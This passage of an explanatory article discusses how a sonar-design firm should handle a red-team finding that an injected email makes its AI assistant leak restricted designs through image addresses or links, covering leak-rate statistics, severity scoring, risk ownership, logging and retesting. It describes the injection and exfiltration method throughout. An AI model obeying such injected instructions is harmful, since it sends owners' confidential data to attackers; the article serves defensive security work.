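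This evidence doesn't show that a model can protect valuable data by itself. The 949 attacks were a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general resistance. OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, another safeguard blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

Both sides therefore accept some containment but disagree about how much a company can rely on the model to resist injections. If an application can access sonar designs, the controls around the model should prevent theft even if it obeys every injection, because a state-backed group can keep trying. A well-trained model is probably enough to protect canteen menus. Training still helps protect the sonar designs, since containment can have gaps and a more resistant model makes them harder to exploit.

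### Severity and who decides

A developer who receives the red team's report may try the email three times, see no leak and close the case. If the leak rate is 1.5% per question, three tries will produce no leak about 96% of the time. The developer would need about 200 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, so the report should give the number of trials and include the logs of the trials that leaked data.

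In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise companies to rank an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. But they don't explain how to score a flaw that attackers can exploit only some of the time.

The sonar firm could base likelihood on the whole period in which the email might sit in a mailbox, which gives a 78% chance of a leak once somebody has sent the email, instead of 1.5%. Nobody can say how likely a foreign state is to send such an email, and a guess would make the result look more exact than it is. The impact is severe, and the leak is irreversible because the firm can't take back a stolen drawing the way it can replace a stolen password. The finding therefore deserves a high rating. It would deserve a low one, even at 78%, if the email could only make the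 assistant give the wrong time for a meeting.

The agencies want companies to specify in their policies who owns the risk of an agent and who is legally accountable for it. At the sonar firm, that should be the director responsible for the designs. The red team can supply the rates, and the team that runs the assistant can estimate the cost of each change. That team shouldn't accept the risk itself, because it benefits from keeping features on and wouldn't bear most of the harm from a leak. If the firm bought the assistant, the vendor may be the only one able to change the model or the web page. The director could then only change access rights and settings or switch features off.

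The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should also decide which actions need human approval. They list sending data out of the network among the actions that should have a checkpoint.

A company should withhold a feature when one successful attack would do serious, lasting harm and the only protection is a control that usually works. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The Five Eyes agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, an agent should never have access to the restricted designs. Many companies will find this too strict, but the director can at least remove the assistant's access to the folder immediately, while the slower changes are under way.

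### Logs and the retest

Suppose the director removes the folder, limits images to approved servers and has the assistant search outside mail only on request. The firm should then log every request that the web page blocks. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal it early. If the page blocks an image address containing project data, the model has probably just followed an injected instruction, and someone should look for the email that carried it that day.

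The agencies also recommend logging which tools an agent used and what it retrieved, and keeping the logs where the agent can't change them. A person should review any request to delete them. These logs get very large and repetitive, so the firm needs automatic alerts for the few events that matter.

The retest has to include new emails, because blocking the old one proves little, as the results for PIGuard show. If the firm had chosen only a filter, it would need about 2,840 questions without a leak to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a leak over 100 questions was below 10%. That result would apply only to the emails it tried.

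The rule about images needs a different test. When outside mail is searched for one question in five, 3,000 questions would return a malicious email about 180 times, and the model would follow the email's instructions about 18 times. Only those 18 or so cases would test the image rule. Testers would do better to write the malicious answers themselves and put hundreds of them straight into the web page. They should also check whether any approved server forwards requests to other addresses, as Microsoft's did.

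Suppose the page blocks every image, but in seven of the 18 cases the model writes a link to the red team's server instead. An engineer would have to click the link for the attack to work, so the firm's plan counts this as a lesser result. The firm follows NVIDIA's advice and displays links as plain text that users must copy, and the red team tests again. The director can then decide whether to restore the restricted folder.

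The agencies recommend regular red-team exercises and tests under changed conditions, such as a different model, new tools or wider access. For the sonar firm, a redesigned web page should also prompt a retest. The firm should keep the previous version of the assistant ready so that it can switch back if the new one leaks data.
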